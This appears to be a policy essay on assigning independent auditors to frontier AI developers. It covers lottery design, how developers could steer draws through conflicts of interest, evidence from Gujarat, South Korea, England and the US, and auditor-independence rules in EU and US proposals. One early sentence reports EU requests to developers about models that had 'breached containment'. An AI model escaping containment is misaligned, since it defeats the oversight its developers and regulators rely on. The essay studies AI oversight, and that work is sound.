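The scientific panel is the most readily available source of experts. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) allows up to 60 members, who serve renewable two-year terms and may not have a job or contract with an AI provider that could affect their independence. The Commission has recruited all 60. It allocates the panel's ordinary tasks by expertise, availability, conflicts of interest and security. At least four-fifths of the members must come from the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway, and this rule may exclude some specialists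 who know the American developers well. Members serve as individuals and cannot delegate their work, so a large evaluation might need an organization with its own staff and equipment. The Commission could look for one through an open call or procurement.

The Commission has used its milder powers first. Its enforcement powers over general-purpose models began to apply on August 2, 2026, and the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 29, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. An Article 92 evaluation could follow if the answers are insufficient. Members of the scientific panel later contributed questions for requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had breached containment, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on November 25. That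 article mentions no evaluation by appointed experts.

The AI Office is also developing something close to the ratings that Anthropic's proposal would use to decide who enters the lottery. At a workshop in July, it and experts from 19 organizations discussed a system for scoring evaluators' qualifications and independence, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. But the scores are for evaluators that developers engage themselves. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) for the workshop expressly excludes experts appointed under Article 92. Europe may therefore end up without ratings for the experts that officials choose, even if it rates the auditors that companies choose.

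### A lottery step by step

Neither Anthropic nor ARI describes how a draw would work. An agency could run one as follows:

1. Publish the list of eligible auditors and close it before the draw, so that nobody can add or remove a name once the result matters.
2. Rule out pairs with a conflict of interest, such as an auditor that owns shares in the developer.
3. Rule out pairs in which the auditor lacks the necessary skills.
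4. Check that each remaining auditor can protect the developer's secrets and has enough free staff.
5. List every complete set of assignments that is still possible and pick one at random.
6. Allow a short period for objections on fixed grounds, such as a conflict that the agency missed, and draw again if an objection succeeds.
7. Fix the auditor's term, perhaps at three years, during which only the agency can remove it.
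8. Draw again when the term ends, leaving out the auditor that has just served.

The agency should announce in advance how it will draw auditors and use a source of random numbers that outsiders can check. Otherwise, officials could repeat the draw in private until they got a result they liked. The agency should also let developers object to an auditor only on narrow grounds, because a vague ground such as "unsuitable" would let a developer reject an auditor for being strict.

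Auditors may want to influence the draw too. An auditor might try to avoid a difficult client by claiming to have no spare staff, or by forming a minor business tie with the client to create a conflict of interest. The agency could require auditors to accept most assignments as a condition of staying in the pool.

### How a small market makes the draw predictable

Suppose there are three developers, A, B and C, and four auditors, each with room for one client. Developer A can get any of the four auditors, B any of the remaining three, and C either of the last two. That gives 4 × 3 × 2, or 24, possible assignments, and A has a 25 percent chance of getting each auditor.

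Now suppose that some auditors have conflicts of interest with A, while B and C have none. If k auditors have conflicts with A, the number of possible assignments is (4 − k) × 3 × 2:

| Auditors with conflicts with A | Possible assignments | A's chance of getting auditor 4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 25% |
| 1 | 18 | 33% |
| 1 and 2 | 12 | 50% |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 6 | 100% |

In the last row, A knows before the draw that it will get auditor 4. Auditors 1, 2 and 3 can still go to B or C, so only the rivals' auditors vary across the six remaining assignments. The conflicts also affect those rivals, which can no longer get auditor 4.

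The agency should choose among complete sets of assignments, because if it drew an auditor for B first, it might pick auditor 4 and leave A without an auditor. If B also had conflicts with auditors 1, 2 and 3, no valid assignment would exist, because A and B would both need auditor 4.

The conflict rule greatly affects how many assignments are possible. If auditor 1 owns shares in A and the agency excludes it only from auditing A, 18 assignments remain. If the agency excludes it from auditing anyone, three auditors are left for three developers, and only six assignments remain. The stricter rule makes sense because an auditor that owns part of A might be too harsh on B, but in a small market it leaves much less to chance.

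Rotation shrinks the pool further. Suppose that in the first round A got auditor 1, B got auditor 2 and C got auditor 3. If no developer may have the same auditor twice in a row, only 11 assignments are possible in the second round. Developer A would then need conflicts with just auditors 2 and 3 to be sure of getting auditor 4.

### How a developer could steer the draw

A developer might create these conflicts deliberately. If A believes that auditor 4 is the most lenient, it could commission a small research project from each of the others. The contracts would rule those auditors out even if the projects were useful and the auditors honest. Hiring an auditor's senior staff or investing in the auditor might have the same effect. A long look-back period makes the tactic more effective, because a single contract would exclude an auditor for years.

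An agency cannot simply ignore a conflict because someone created it on purpose, since an auditor that depends on A's money is still a poor choice to examine A. It could do four other things:

- Forbid developers to offer contracts, investments or jobs to any auditor in the pool without the agency's consent.
- Require auditors to end or undo a tie that arises after the list closes. If the tie involves only one employee, that person could stay off the audit.
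- Send government examiners, at the developer's expense, if the developer caused the conflict.
- Refuse to hold a draw for a developer unless at least three auditors are eligible, and widen the pool when there are fewer.

Banning such deals in advance would help most, because the other measures require someone to notice the tie or prove why it exists. The ban would have to cover every auditor in the pool, not just the developer's current one. Government examiners are a useful backup, and the largest developers already work with them. According to Anthropic's *Policy* page, the company submits its systems to CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute for testing before release.

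Many existing ties are innocent but would cause the same problem. METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce all have agreements with OpenAI, and METR, SecureBio and Accenture work with Anthropic. If every current agreement counted as a conflict, the draw for OpenAI's auditor would exclude most of the specialists that know frontier models best. The first draw should therefore treat past audits differently from consulting work. An agency could admit auditors that had only examined the developer and exclude those that had helped build the safeguards being audited.

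### Alternatives to a full lottery

A government can take the choice away from developers only in part, or replace chance with the judgment of officials.

| Variant | Who picks the auditor | How a developer could still influence the result |
|---|---|---|
| Full lottery | The agency, by drawing from all eligible auditors | Create conflicts |
| Choice on merit | Officials, who select the best match | Lobby the officials |
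| Shortlist with strikes | The agency, by drawing from the names the developer leaves on a list | Strike the strictest auditors |
| Developer's choice plus a drawn second auditor | The developer picks one and the agency draws another | Pick a lenient first auditor |
| Forced rotation | The developer, which must change auditors after a fixed term | Pick a lenient successor |

Letting officials choose auditors on merit suits work in which skills vary widely. If only one auditor understands a developer's biological safeguards, officials can send that auditor. A lottery limited to auditors who pass a strict skills test would give the same result, because only that auditor would qualify. The two methods differ only when several auditors qualify. A lottery may then pass over a clearly better auditor, but it gives officials less room for favoritism.

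Strikes let a developer avoid an auditor it distrusts without proving anything. Suppose everyone knows which of four auditors is the strictest and which is the most lenient. The agency draws three names at random, the developer strikes one, and the agency picks one of the remaining two at random. The most lenient auditor makes the list 75 percent of the time and then has an even chance of selection, so it gets the job 37.5 percent of the time instead of 25 percent. The strictest auditor never gets the job, because the developer always strikes it. With two strikes, the most lenient auditor gets the job 75 percent of the time. Strict auditors would lose work, so r would no longer be zero.

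A second auditor, drawn by lottery, acts as a check on the one the developer chose. Suppose a competent auditor has a 20 percent chance of missing a serious weakness. If both auditors are honest and their mistakes are independent, the chance that both miss it is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 percent. If the developer's auditor hides what it finds, the second auditor still has an 80 percent chance of finding the weakness, the same as a single auditor picked by lottery. The auditors must not compare results before they report, or one might adopt the other's conclusion.

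Under ARI's plan, a marked difference between the two reports would trigger a review, but an auditor could lose its accreditation only if officials found bad faith. This limit matters because honest auditors may also disagree. The plan is also expensive, because with two auditors in each of five domains, a developer could face ten examinations, though one organization might cover several domains.

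The market of three developers and four auditors would not have enough auditors to give every developer two. If each developer chose a different auditor, one would be left over, and each year the agency could send it to one developer drawn at random. The developers would know who the second auditor was, but not which developer it would visit. The chance of exposing a weakness that an auditor had hidden would be 1/3 × 0.8, or about 27 percent. In the earlier $60 million example, leniency was profitable only if the chance of exposure was below 15 percent, so this check would be enough to deter it if officials could tell a hidden weakness from an honest mistake. For a market this small, it seems more practical than assigning every auditor at random.

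Forced rotation changes less, because the developer still picks each auditor, but it does reduce what an auditor can gain by pleasing its client. In the earlier example, an auditor's future profits from one developer were worth $18 million. If the auditor could serve only three more years, they would be worth about $4.9 million. This makes leniency less tempting for an auditor with other clients to lose. It has less effect on an auditor with no other work, because that auditor would also lose less if it were exposed. Rotation may also discourage an auditor from hiding problems, because its successor will examine the same company. But if the developer can choose one lenient auditor after another, nobody may ever expose the problems.

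### Objections to assignment

A lottery could send a cybersecurity firm to examine biological safeguards. Testing skills before the draw would prevent this, and so would a separate draw for each kind of risk. ARI would accredit auditors by domain, so a biology specialist would not need to understand cyberattacks. But each domain would have a smaller pool, making its draw easier to predict. An agency could instead draw one lead auditor from a wider pool and let it subcontract the specialist work. The developer would then need to have no say in choosing subcontractors, or it could still shop for lenient ones. Only having more auditors would allow both a good match and an unpredictable draw. Brundage and colleagues list rapid growth in auditor capacity among the conditions for effective auditing.

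Developers can also object that they would have to keep explaining their systems to new auditors. If an auditor needed six months to learn how a company works, that would take up half of a one-year term but only a sixth of a three-year term. The outgoing auditor could shorten this period by handing over its records. Losing some familiarity may also be worthwhile, because in the factory audits that Short and colleagues studied, teams that had visited a supplier before reported fewer violations. ARI would rotate government examiners too.

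Every new auditor also gives more people access to a developer's secrets. If auditors served three-year terms, a company would open its systems to two to four of them over 12 years, depending on whether earlier ones returned. It might otherwise have had only one. A leak could help a rival or let criminals copy a dangerous model. Anthropic would require evaluators with sensitive access to keep security proportionate to the harm a breach could cause. Auditors could also work on the developer's own hardware, as METR does at Anthropic, and leave with no copies. Europe's power to switch off a developer's logging might remove the only way to trace a leak. An agency could let a neutral party keep the logs, so that the developer could not watch the evaluation but investigators could check them later.

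If officials choose auditors at their own discretion, they could send a gentle auditor to a political ally and a harsh one to a critic. ARI complains that the Trump administration regularly blocks model releases on criteria it has not specified, and a developer that shared this view would be unlikely to trust the same officials to pick its auditor. A lottery reduces this danger without removing it, because officials still decide which auditors are eligible and which conflicts of interest count. An agency that wanted to protect a company could disqualify the strictest auditors before the draw. This would be harder to do unnoticed if the agency had to publish its ratings and its reasons for excluding anyone, and if auditors could appeal to a court.

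Finally, an auditor that cannot win clients has less reason to improve. Under a plain lottery, an auditor that invests in better tests gets no more work than one that barely qualifies. A lottery would therefore lose much of the innovation that Hadfield and Clark expect from competition, though developers that choose their own auditors may reward leniency as readily as skill. An agency could give better auditors a greater chance in the draw. With four auditors and one developer, an equal draw gives each auditor a 25 percent chance. If the best-rated auditor got two tickets and the others one each, its chance would be 40 percent and theirs 20 percent each.

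Auditors would then compete to impress the agency, so the system would depend on whether its ratings measured good auditing. Anthropic's example of a rating criterion, the rigor of an auditor's public reasoning, would favor auditors whose contracts let them publish. In its *Call for participants* for a January 2027 workshop on embedded evaluators, the European Commission asks how to count the evaluators' non-public work and who could grade them. The agency would also have to limit how much high ratings improved an auditor's chance of selection, because in a small pool a large advantage would let developers guess which auditor was coming.

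## What happened where regulators assigned auditors

The evidence on government assignment of auditors comes from fields other than AI. Gujarat, a state in western India, assigned pollution auditors to factories by lottery. South Korea's regulators choose some companies' financial auditors, and in England one body appoints the auditors of nearly all local authorities. The U.S. Congress told a regulator to consider assigning credit raters, but the regulator never assigned them. Only Gujarat ran a controlled experiment, so its results are the strongest evidence.

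### Gujarat's old system

Gujarat's High Court created India's first system of private environmental audits in 1996 because government inspections had failed to enforce pollution limits. Factories likely to pollute heavily had to submit an audit every year, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and sent a report to the factory and the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state regulator.

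On paper, Gujarat already had strict rules for auditors. Audit teams had to meet technical standards and get recertified by the board every two years. A team could audit at most 15 factories a year, and an audit firm could serve the same factory for no more than three years in a row. The board could decertify auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

Many auditors charged so little that they probably did not do the work. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues estimate in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) that a proper audit of a textile mill, the most common kind of factory in their study, cost about 40,000 rupees, or $800. Factories reported paying 24,000 rupees on average, and auditors and factories said a report could cost as little as 10,000. At such prices, auditors often could not have taken all the required samples. The board considered the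 reports too unreliable to use for enforcement and gave them only a cursory review.

### The experiment

The board and four economists, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, tested a different system on 473 factories in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's largest cities. A lottery put 233 factories into the new system for 2009 and 2010, while the other 240 kept choosing their own auditors. The new system had four parts:

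- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid auditors a fixed 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced back-checks, in which they repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on their accuracy. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average stayed the same.

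To score accuracy, the researchers subtracted the back-check reading from the auditor's reading for each pollutant, then divided the result by the standard deviation of the back-check readings, a measure of how widely those readings varied. This put all the pollutants on one scale, so the researchers could average the scores. A perfect match scored zero. If an auditor reported 100 units where the back-check found 150, and the standard deviation was 100, the score was −0.5.

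The colleges had little reason to protect the auditors or the factories, because their own licenses covered a different class of factory. Late in the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of factories that had chosen their own auditors. Those auditors did not expect the checks, so the researchers could compare auditors' honesty under the two systems.

### Effects on false reports

Under the old system, auditors falsified readings on a large scale. They reported that 93 percent of factories met the limit for suspended particulates, a form of air pollution, but 59 percent of back-check readings exceeded it. Most of the auditors' readings fell between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, low enough for a factory to pass but not so low as to look suspicious.

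| Measure | Factories that chose their auditor | Factories with an assigned auditor |
|---|---|---|
| False reports of compliance, as a share of all readings | 29% | 5% |
| Auditors' particulate readings at 75–100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check particulate readings at 75–100% of the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Average understatement of pollution, in standard deviations | 0.30 | 0.09 |

The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80 percent but did not end them. Assigned auditors still reported far more readings just below the particulate limit than the back-checks found.

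In 2010, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked for factories in both groups. These firms were less likely to report that a factory met the limits when they had been assigned to it than when the factory had hired them. The improvement therefore did not come from more honest firms joining the new system. For AI, this suggests that an auditor who is lenient when a client hires it may be stricter on other terms.

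### Effects on pollution

About six months after the last audit visits, the researchers measured pollution again and found it was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average at factories in the new system. J-PAL, the research network the four economists belong to, puts the reduction at 28 percent in its summary, *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Water pollution fell most, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

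Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limits barely rose. Honest reports seem to have changed behavior mainly where factories expected punishment. When a factory exceeded a limit more than tenfold, the board threatened to close it or cut off its power more than 70 percent of the time. It did so less than 10 percent of the time when a factory was less than 50 percent over.

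The size of the average effect is uncertain because it depends partly on a few very dirty factories that had chosen their own auditors. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme 1 percent of readings, the estimated reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations. They believe the extreme readings were real because those factories had a history of violations.

### Which parts of the package worked?

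Each factory in the new system got every part of it, so the experiment cannot show how much each part contributed. Duflo and colleagues had too few factories to test the parts separately.

Paying auditors for accuracy is the part of the reform with the best separate evidence. Reported pollution at factories with assigned auditors fell during 2009, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the bonus began in 2010. The other factories showed no such jump. This timing is consistent with the bonus causing the jump, though something else could have changed at the same time. The bonus cannot explain the reform's whole effect, because assigned auditors were already reporting more pollution than other auditors did in 2009.

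There is weaker evidence that back-checks alone made audits more accurate. When the colleges began to visit factories that had chosen their own auditors, audit firms that had recently had a client back-checked reported more accurately at other factories in that group. The firms apparently realized they might be checked there too.

Random assignment and fixed pay have no separate evidence at all. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other:

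- With back-checks but no assignment, a reputation for leniency would still win an auditor work.
- With assignment but no regulated fee, the price might not cover the cost of taking samples.
- With higher pay but no back-checks, auditors could keep the extra money and go on inventing readings.

In the leniency inequality, assignment removes the risk of losing a client (r), back-checks raise the chance of exposure (q), and better pay gives an auditor more to lose (L). The experiment tested all the parts together, so a government that copied only the lottery would be relying on this reasoning rather than on evidence from the experiment.

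The experiment had other limits. It lasted two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors. Around 30 percent of factories in both groups submitted no audit in a typical year. The researchers estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per factory and brought benefits of $7,300, but they call these figures far from definitive.

### What Gujarat did next

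Gujarat's board approved changes to its audit scheme in 2012 and issued a revised version in January 2015, according to 3ie, a funder of the study. Since March 2015, software has assigned auditors at random throughout the state, so neither officials nor auditors can decide who audits a factory. Each factory pays a fixed fee. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* describes the two main changes, random assignment and checks on auditors' accuracy, as part of the package that the researchers had tested. Simpliance's *Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB) Issues Office Orders* (2020) shows that the board was still assigning auditors at random in 2020.

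The lottery remained in use, but supervision seems to have been poor. *Other important issues*, a chapter of the Comptroller and Auditor General of India's 2022 report on air pollution in Gujarat, reviews audit reports from 2017 to 2019 on 26 plants in industries such as power, steel and oil refining. Only six of the audit reports estimated the total quantity of pollutants a plant released, and five of those estimates were wrong. Auditors' air readings also did not match those from the board's inspections and continuous monitors. The national auditor concluded that missing data and the board's failure to publish the reports defeated the "very purpose" of the scheme.

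Some of this criticism is about what the reports covered, not whether the auditors were honest. The state replied that its limits apply to the concentration of pollutants, not the total quantity. But back-checks are meant to catch mismatched readings, and the board had few people to pursue them. The number of permits the board had granted rose from about 21,000 to 73,500 between 2008 and 2020, and the state abolished 223 of the board's posts in 2018.

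Other Indian authorities have adopted parts of the system. The Odisha State Pollution Control Board (2017) in eastern India picks auditors at random and pays them itself, at rates it sets. But it exempts moderately polluting factories from routine inspection if they submit an audit, so it has fewer readings of its own to compare with the auditors'.

In August 2025, India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules under which registered auditors receive audits "by a random assignment method". The rules bar auditors from examining work they helped prepare and from having family or business ties to the project. They leave fees to later guidelines. Another clause refers to audits that the project's owner assigns, so it is unclear how many audits will be assigned randomly. Some environmentalists fear that private auditors will let industry do as it likes,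 according to Hindustan Times' *Indian govt amends environmental guidelines to slash industrial red tape*.

### South Korea: designated auditors for company accounts

South Korea has assigned auditors to companies with problems since 1991, according to *New Auditors' Decisions for Released Firms from the Mandatory Auditor Designation Rule*. A law that took full effect in November 2018 led to a broader scheme, called periodic designation, which also covers companies that have done nothing wrong. A company chooses its auditor for six years, and the regulator chooses for the next three. The first designated audits under the scheme covered 2020. The company still pays the auditor when the regulator chooses.

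Researchers disagree about whether designation improved financial audits. They can't observe audit quality directly, so they look for signs of it in companies' accounts. Kim and Kim, in *Does Periodic Audit Firm Designation Improve Financial Reporting Quality?*, studied earnings smoothing, in which managers shift profits between years to make results look steady. They found that designation was associated with better reporting.

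Research that the government commissioned from the Korean Accounting Association was less favorable. The association examined discretionary accruals (the part of reported profit that depends heavily on managers' estimates) and corrections that followed audits. It found no clear improvement, according to Asia Economy's *Dimmed Accounting Reform*. Asia Economy's *Accounting Association Also Raises Need to Ease Designated Audit* reports that quality improved only just before a change of auditor. If the prospect of a successor made auditors more careful, forced rotation alone could bring the same benefit.

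The Korean study *주기적 감사인 지정기업과 자유수임 기업의 감사품질 및 지정기간 종료의 효과* finds that audit quality fell after designation ended and companies could again choose their own auditors. But the fall may have come from having a new auditor who did not yet know the company, rather than from the freedom to choose, because audit quality was about the same at companies that had changed auditors for other reasons.

The average audit fee for a listed South Korean company more than doubled, from 125 million won in 2017 to 283 million won in 2021, according to Asia Economy's *"Excessive Corporate Burden"... Auditor Designation System Undergoes Overhaul After 4 Years*. The same reforms also introduced standard audit hours and required audits of companies' internal controls, so designation was not the only cause of the increase.

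Comparing companies in the same year gives a better idea of what designation cost. In 2020 and 2021, companies under periodic designation paid more for fewer hours of work than companies that chose their own auditors, according to the Accounting Association. Designated auditors' hourly fees rose by about 20 percent in 2020 and 13 percent in 2021, or 36 percent in all. The Korean study of what happened after designation also reports that companies paid more, but it reports longer hours under designation.

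Companies complain that they have to accept whatever fee a designated auditor demands, as Asia Economy's *"Designated Audit Power Abuse" vs "Compliant Accounting Firms"* reports. They also object to the cost of changing auditors so often. Under designation, companies can no longer limit an auditor's fees or strictness by threatening to leave. Gujarat avoided the fee problem by fixing the fee.

South Korea's government began to revise the rules in 2022. In 2023 it kept the cycle in which companies choose their auditor for six years and the regulator assigns one for the next three, but it reduced the grounds for assigning auditors to problem companies. In 2024 it proposed exempting companies with very good governance from the periodic assignment. This may reward companies whose directors already supervise auditors well, but it also gives every company a reason to lobby over what counts as good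 governance.

### England: low fees and late audits

England's local authorities may appoint their own auditors, but nearly all have joined a national scheme. Public Sector Audit Appointments, a company that the Local Government Association set up, hires accounting firms and decides which authorities each one audits. It also sets the fees, collects them from the authorities and pays the firms. An authority in the scheme therefore cannot choose a lenient auditor or bargain with the one it gets.

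The company's first contracts began with the accounts for 2018/19 and cut standard fees by 23 percent. Auditors completed 87 percent of audits on time for 2017/18, fewer than 60 percent for 2018/19 and 1 percent for 2022/23. By September 2023, 918 audits were overdue. The government then set a final deadline of December 13, 2024 for all accounts up to 2022/23. Auditors met it in hundreds of cases by issuing a disclaimer, which states that they could not form an opinion on the accounts.

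Central appointment probably did not cause the backlog by itself. A public body, the Audit Commission, had appointed councils' auditors for decades without a comparable backlog. Scotland also appoints auditors centrally and has not had delays on England's scale.

Low fees and staff shortages are more likely causes, and each made the other worse. Tony Redmond, who reviewed the system for the government in 2020, judged that fees were at least 25 percent too low for the work required. Firms struggled to recruit and keep people who understood local government accounts. The pandemic, stricter demands from the regulator that inspects auditors, and poor draft accounts from councils also added to the delays.

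Central appointment made the pricing mistake more damaging because one set of contracts covered almost every authority. If councils had hired their own auditors, some might have paid more and had their audits on time. Fees rose by about 150 percent under the next contracts, starting with the 2023/24 accounts, but firms could not train experienced auditors that quickly.

### The American plan to assign credit raters

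Congress considered having rating agencies assigned to bond issuers after the 2008 financial crisis, in which many bonds failed despite the high ratings their issuers had paid for. Senator Al Franken proposed that a public body choose which agency gave each structured finance product (a bond backed by a pool of loans such as mortgages) its first rating. Issuers could still have bought more ratings from agencies they chose.

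Section 939F of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 included a weaker version of the plan. It required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to study the assignment of rating agencies, including how to measure the accuracy of ratings. The SEC would then set up an assignment system by rule, as it judged "necessary or appropriate", but the section set no deadline for the rule. The SEC had to use Franken's system unless it decided that an alternative would better serve the public and investors, according to *Franken Amendment (Section 939F)*, a summary by the law firm Chapman and Cutler.

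The study appeared in December 2012. The SEC's *Report to Congress on Assigned Credit Ratings* (2012) was the work of its staff, and the commissioners expressed no view on it. The staff considered three options, as the law firm Orrick explains:

- assign rating agencies to issuers;
- change an existing program meant to help agencies that the issuer has not hired publish their own ratings;
- find other ways to pay agencies that would encourage accuracy.

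The staff recommended a public discussion rather than choosing among them. The SEC held the discussion on May 14, 2013, but no assignment rule followed.

The law gave the SEC wide discretion and no deadline, which made it easy to do nothing. The industry also kept opposing assignment. The Structured Finance Association (2021), a trade group, argued that assignment would replace one conflict of interest with another, reduce competition and worsen service. It also objected that a small board's judgment would replace that of many investors and influence how much issuers pay to borrow.

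The objection about investors' judgment is weaker for AI. Investors who distrust a rating can refuse to buy the bond or demand more interest. People whom a frontier model might harm usually cannot protect themselves this way, so a public body that chose the auditor would not replace any choice of theirs. The objection about new conflicts applies equally to AI and bonds.

Because the SEC never tried assignment, nobody knows whether it would have made ratings more accurate. The episode suggests that lawmakers who want assignment for AI should set a date for it. California's experts recommended only that the state consider assigning evaluations, and a law in those terms could easily end as section 939F did, without anyone being assigned.

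### How far the evidence applies to frontier AI

Gujarat's experiment had 473 factories and, in its first year, 42 audit firms. Frontier AI has only a handful of large developers, which weakens random back-checks. If an auditor falsifies reports on ten factories and each report has an independent 20 percent chance of a back-check, the chance that at least one is checked is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 percent. For an auditor with only one client, the chance is 20 percent.

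But a small market also makes it affordable to check every audit. An agency could have a second team repeat a fifth of the tests in each audit, instead of checking one audit in five. An auditor that falsified many results would then probably be caught even if it had only one client.

Repeating a test is useful only if the model has not changed. In Gujarat, the typical back-check took place 10 days after the audit, with the same equipment at the same place in the factory. An AI developer could change a model or its safeguards in that time, so a different result would not show that the auditor had lied. The agency would need to make developers keep the version the auditor tested, along with its safeguards and settings.

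A second team can check some parts of an AI audit by repeating a measurement, such as how often a safeguard blocks dangerous requests. But much of an audit involves judgments with no agreed measurement, such as whether a safety framework is good enough. Two honest auditors may disagree about these, so an accuracy bonus could reward an auditor for guessing the second team's opinion. Korea's financial audits may be a better comparison for such judgments than Gujarat's pollution readings, and the evidence that assigning auditors helped in Korea is mixed.

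Frontier AI also starts from a better position than Gujarat, where many auditors apparently invented their readings. METR, by contrast, has openly criticized Anthropic's reasoning. If few AI auditors falsify anything, assigning auditors could hardly reduce false reports by 80 percent, though it might achieve more once audits are compulsory.

Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than one year when they must first learn a client's business. Korea's assignments last three years, though companies there still complain about frequent changes of auditor.

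Fees may be the hardest detail to get right. If an assigned AI auditor could set its own price, the developer would have to pay it, as Korean companies say they must. A fixed fee prevents this, but officials would have to price work that few people have done before. If they set the fee too low, auditors' best staff could leave for the AI companies, and assigned auditors might then fall behind, as England's did. An agency that is unsure of the right fee should therefore set it high, since overpaying would cost the largest developers little.

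## Rules against financial ties and other ways to pay auditors

Even when a regulator picks a developer's auditor and sets its fee, the auditor may still own shares in the developer, sell it consulting or hope to work there. No-financial-relationship rules limit such ties. Most bar the auditor from owning shares in the developer or charging fees that depend on the audit's result, but let the developer pay for the audit. If the rules banned that payment too, someone else would have to pay for the audit.

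### The ties, from result-based fees to the audit fee

A fee that depends on the audit's result is the narrowest financial tie and the easiest to condemn. If a developer offers $4 million for a favorable report and $2 million for an unfavorable one, it is paying $2 million extra for the favorable result, since the work costs the same either way. The accuracy bonus in Gujarat was different because auditors earned it when their reports matched an independent check, whatever the check found.

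Shares can have a similar effect. An auditor that holds $5 million of a developer's shares loses $100,000 if its report cuts the share price by 2 percent. A developer that owns part of its auditor can also influence the auditor's budget and choice of leaders. Small indirect holdings matter much less. Someone with $500,000 in an index fund that keeps 3 percent of its money in the same developer would lose only $300 from the same drop in share price.

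A developer that buys other services from its auditor can use them to reward leniency without changing the audit fee. In 2000, Arthur Andersen earned $25 million from auditing Enron and another $27 million from other work for it. An auditor that helped build a safeguard would also have to judge its own work. Income from other clients may also create a conflict of interest. A consultancy that installs a developer's models in banks and hospitals could lose sales if an audit finds those models unsafe.

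An audit organization with no ties to a developer may still employ people who have them. Brundage and colleagues point out that many experts on frontier AI own shares in frontier developers. Job moves also create ties, since a developer's former employee may be slow to criticize safeguards they once ran, and an auditor who wants a job at the developer may avoid offending it.

Nonprofits that take no fees depend on donors, who may have stakes in developers. Kahn reports that AVERI, Miles Brundage's think tank, has accepted donations from current and former employees of frontier AI companies, though not from executives. Brundage says these donors want more accountability. AVERI's work is to promote auditing, and such donations would matter more at an organization that audited the donors' employers.

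Free model access and computing credits are payments in kind. Suppose a nonprofit auditor charges no fee, raises $8 million from donors and gets $2 million of free computing from a developer it audits. A fifth of its resources then come from that developer. Some of this support is unavoidable because nobody can test a model without running it. A law could treat the computing an audit needs as part of the access a developer must provide, and treat credits for the auditor's other research as payment.

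The audit fee is the most common financial tie, because nearly every private auditor that earns its living from audits has it. It is also the hardest to ban, even though an auditor that depends on future fees has a reason to be lenient.

### What "no financial interest" covers

The July 2026 text of the FRONTIER Act, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, would bar a developer from hiring an auditor for its annual compliance audit if "either the developer or the third party has a financial interest in the other". The same passage, section 4(c), lets the developer pay the auditor as long as neither the payment nor its size depends on the results, so "financial interest" cannot include the ordinary fee. The bill doesn't define the term, so it is unclear whether a large consulting contract or a gift of computing credits would count. The ban applies to the auditor as an organization.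 The auditor must disclose its staff's conflicts of interest in its report, but the bill does not expressly forbid them.

For licensed IVOs, the bill leaves the details of the independence rules to the Under Secretary. It bans result-based fees only for compliance audits, so the Under Secretary would have to write a similar ban for IVOs. The rules for IVOs could be stricter than those for compliance audits, because they must ensure "adequate independence from the artificial intelligence industry" and not just from the company under audit. They might exclude an auditor that owns shares in a rival developer. The Government Accountability Office, which examines federal programs for Congress, would also report every year on how independent IVOs are and what threatens their independence.

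California's AB 1405, which became law in September 2026, sets a general test for auditors' independence. An auditor may not do a covered audit if it has any financial, business, employment or other tie that "would reasonably be expected to impair" its independence or objectivity, according to the enacted text in CalMatters. "Reasonable compensation" for the audit does not by itself disqualify an auditor, but an inflated fee might.

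This test is broad enough to cover donors and computing credits, but it leaves more room for argument than an earlier version did. A 2025 analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee describes that version as a ban on any financial interest in the client except payment for the audit. Read literally, the ban would have disqualified an auditor that held a single share. The enacted law can allow trivial holdings, but it also lets an auditor with a substantial holding argue that no reasonable person would worry about it.

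AB 1405 also has specific rules about work and jobs:

- An auditor may not evaluate anything that it materially designed, developed, implemented or operated for the client.
- A person working on an audit may not seek, negotiate or accept a job with the client during the audit.
- An auditor may not assign someone to an audit if, in the preceding 12 months, the client employed that person in a job with material responsibility for, or participation in, the subject of the audit.

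The 12-month rule is narrow. An engineer who ran a developer's biological safeguards until June could not audit them in December, but a former salesperson could join the audit team immediately. Earlier drafts would have barred auditors from auditing any client that had employed them in the previous 12 months, and from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The enacted law has no waiting period after an audit, so an auditor can start negotiating for a job with the client as soon as the audit ends.

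Anthropic defines an independent evaluator as one that has no financial interest in the developer and whose reviewers have no "major conflicts of interest". Evaluators would have to certify their independence, which could mean disclosing their funding, pay, shareholdings, board seats and jobs. Anthropic also suggests that the government could punish the developer if its evaluator is not independent enough, with penalties such as fines or a ban on releasing further models until the developer corrects the violation. Developers would then have a reason to check their auditors' ties, which they would lack if the only penalty were the auditor losing its license.

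Auditors have begun to write rules for themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum, which METR, Transluce, SecureBio and others founded in December 2025, has published a standard called AEF-1. It requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence, and rejects payment that depends on results, according to Brundage and colleagues. The forum's members understand the practical problems better than most legislators, but they also have a reason to allow arrangements they rely on, such as free access.

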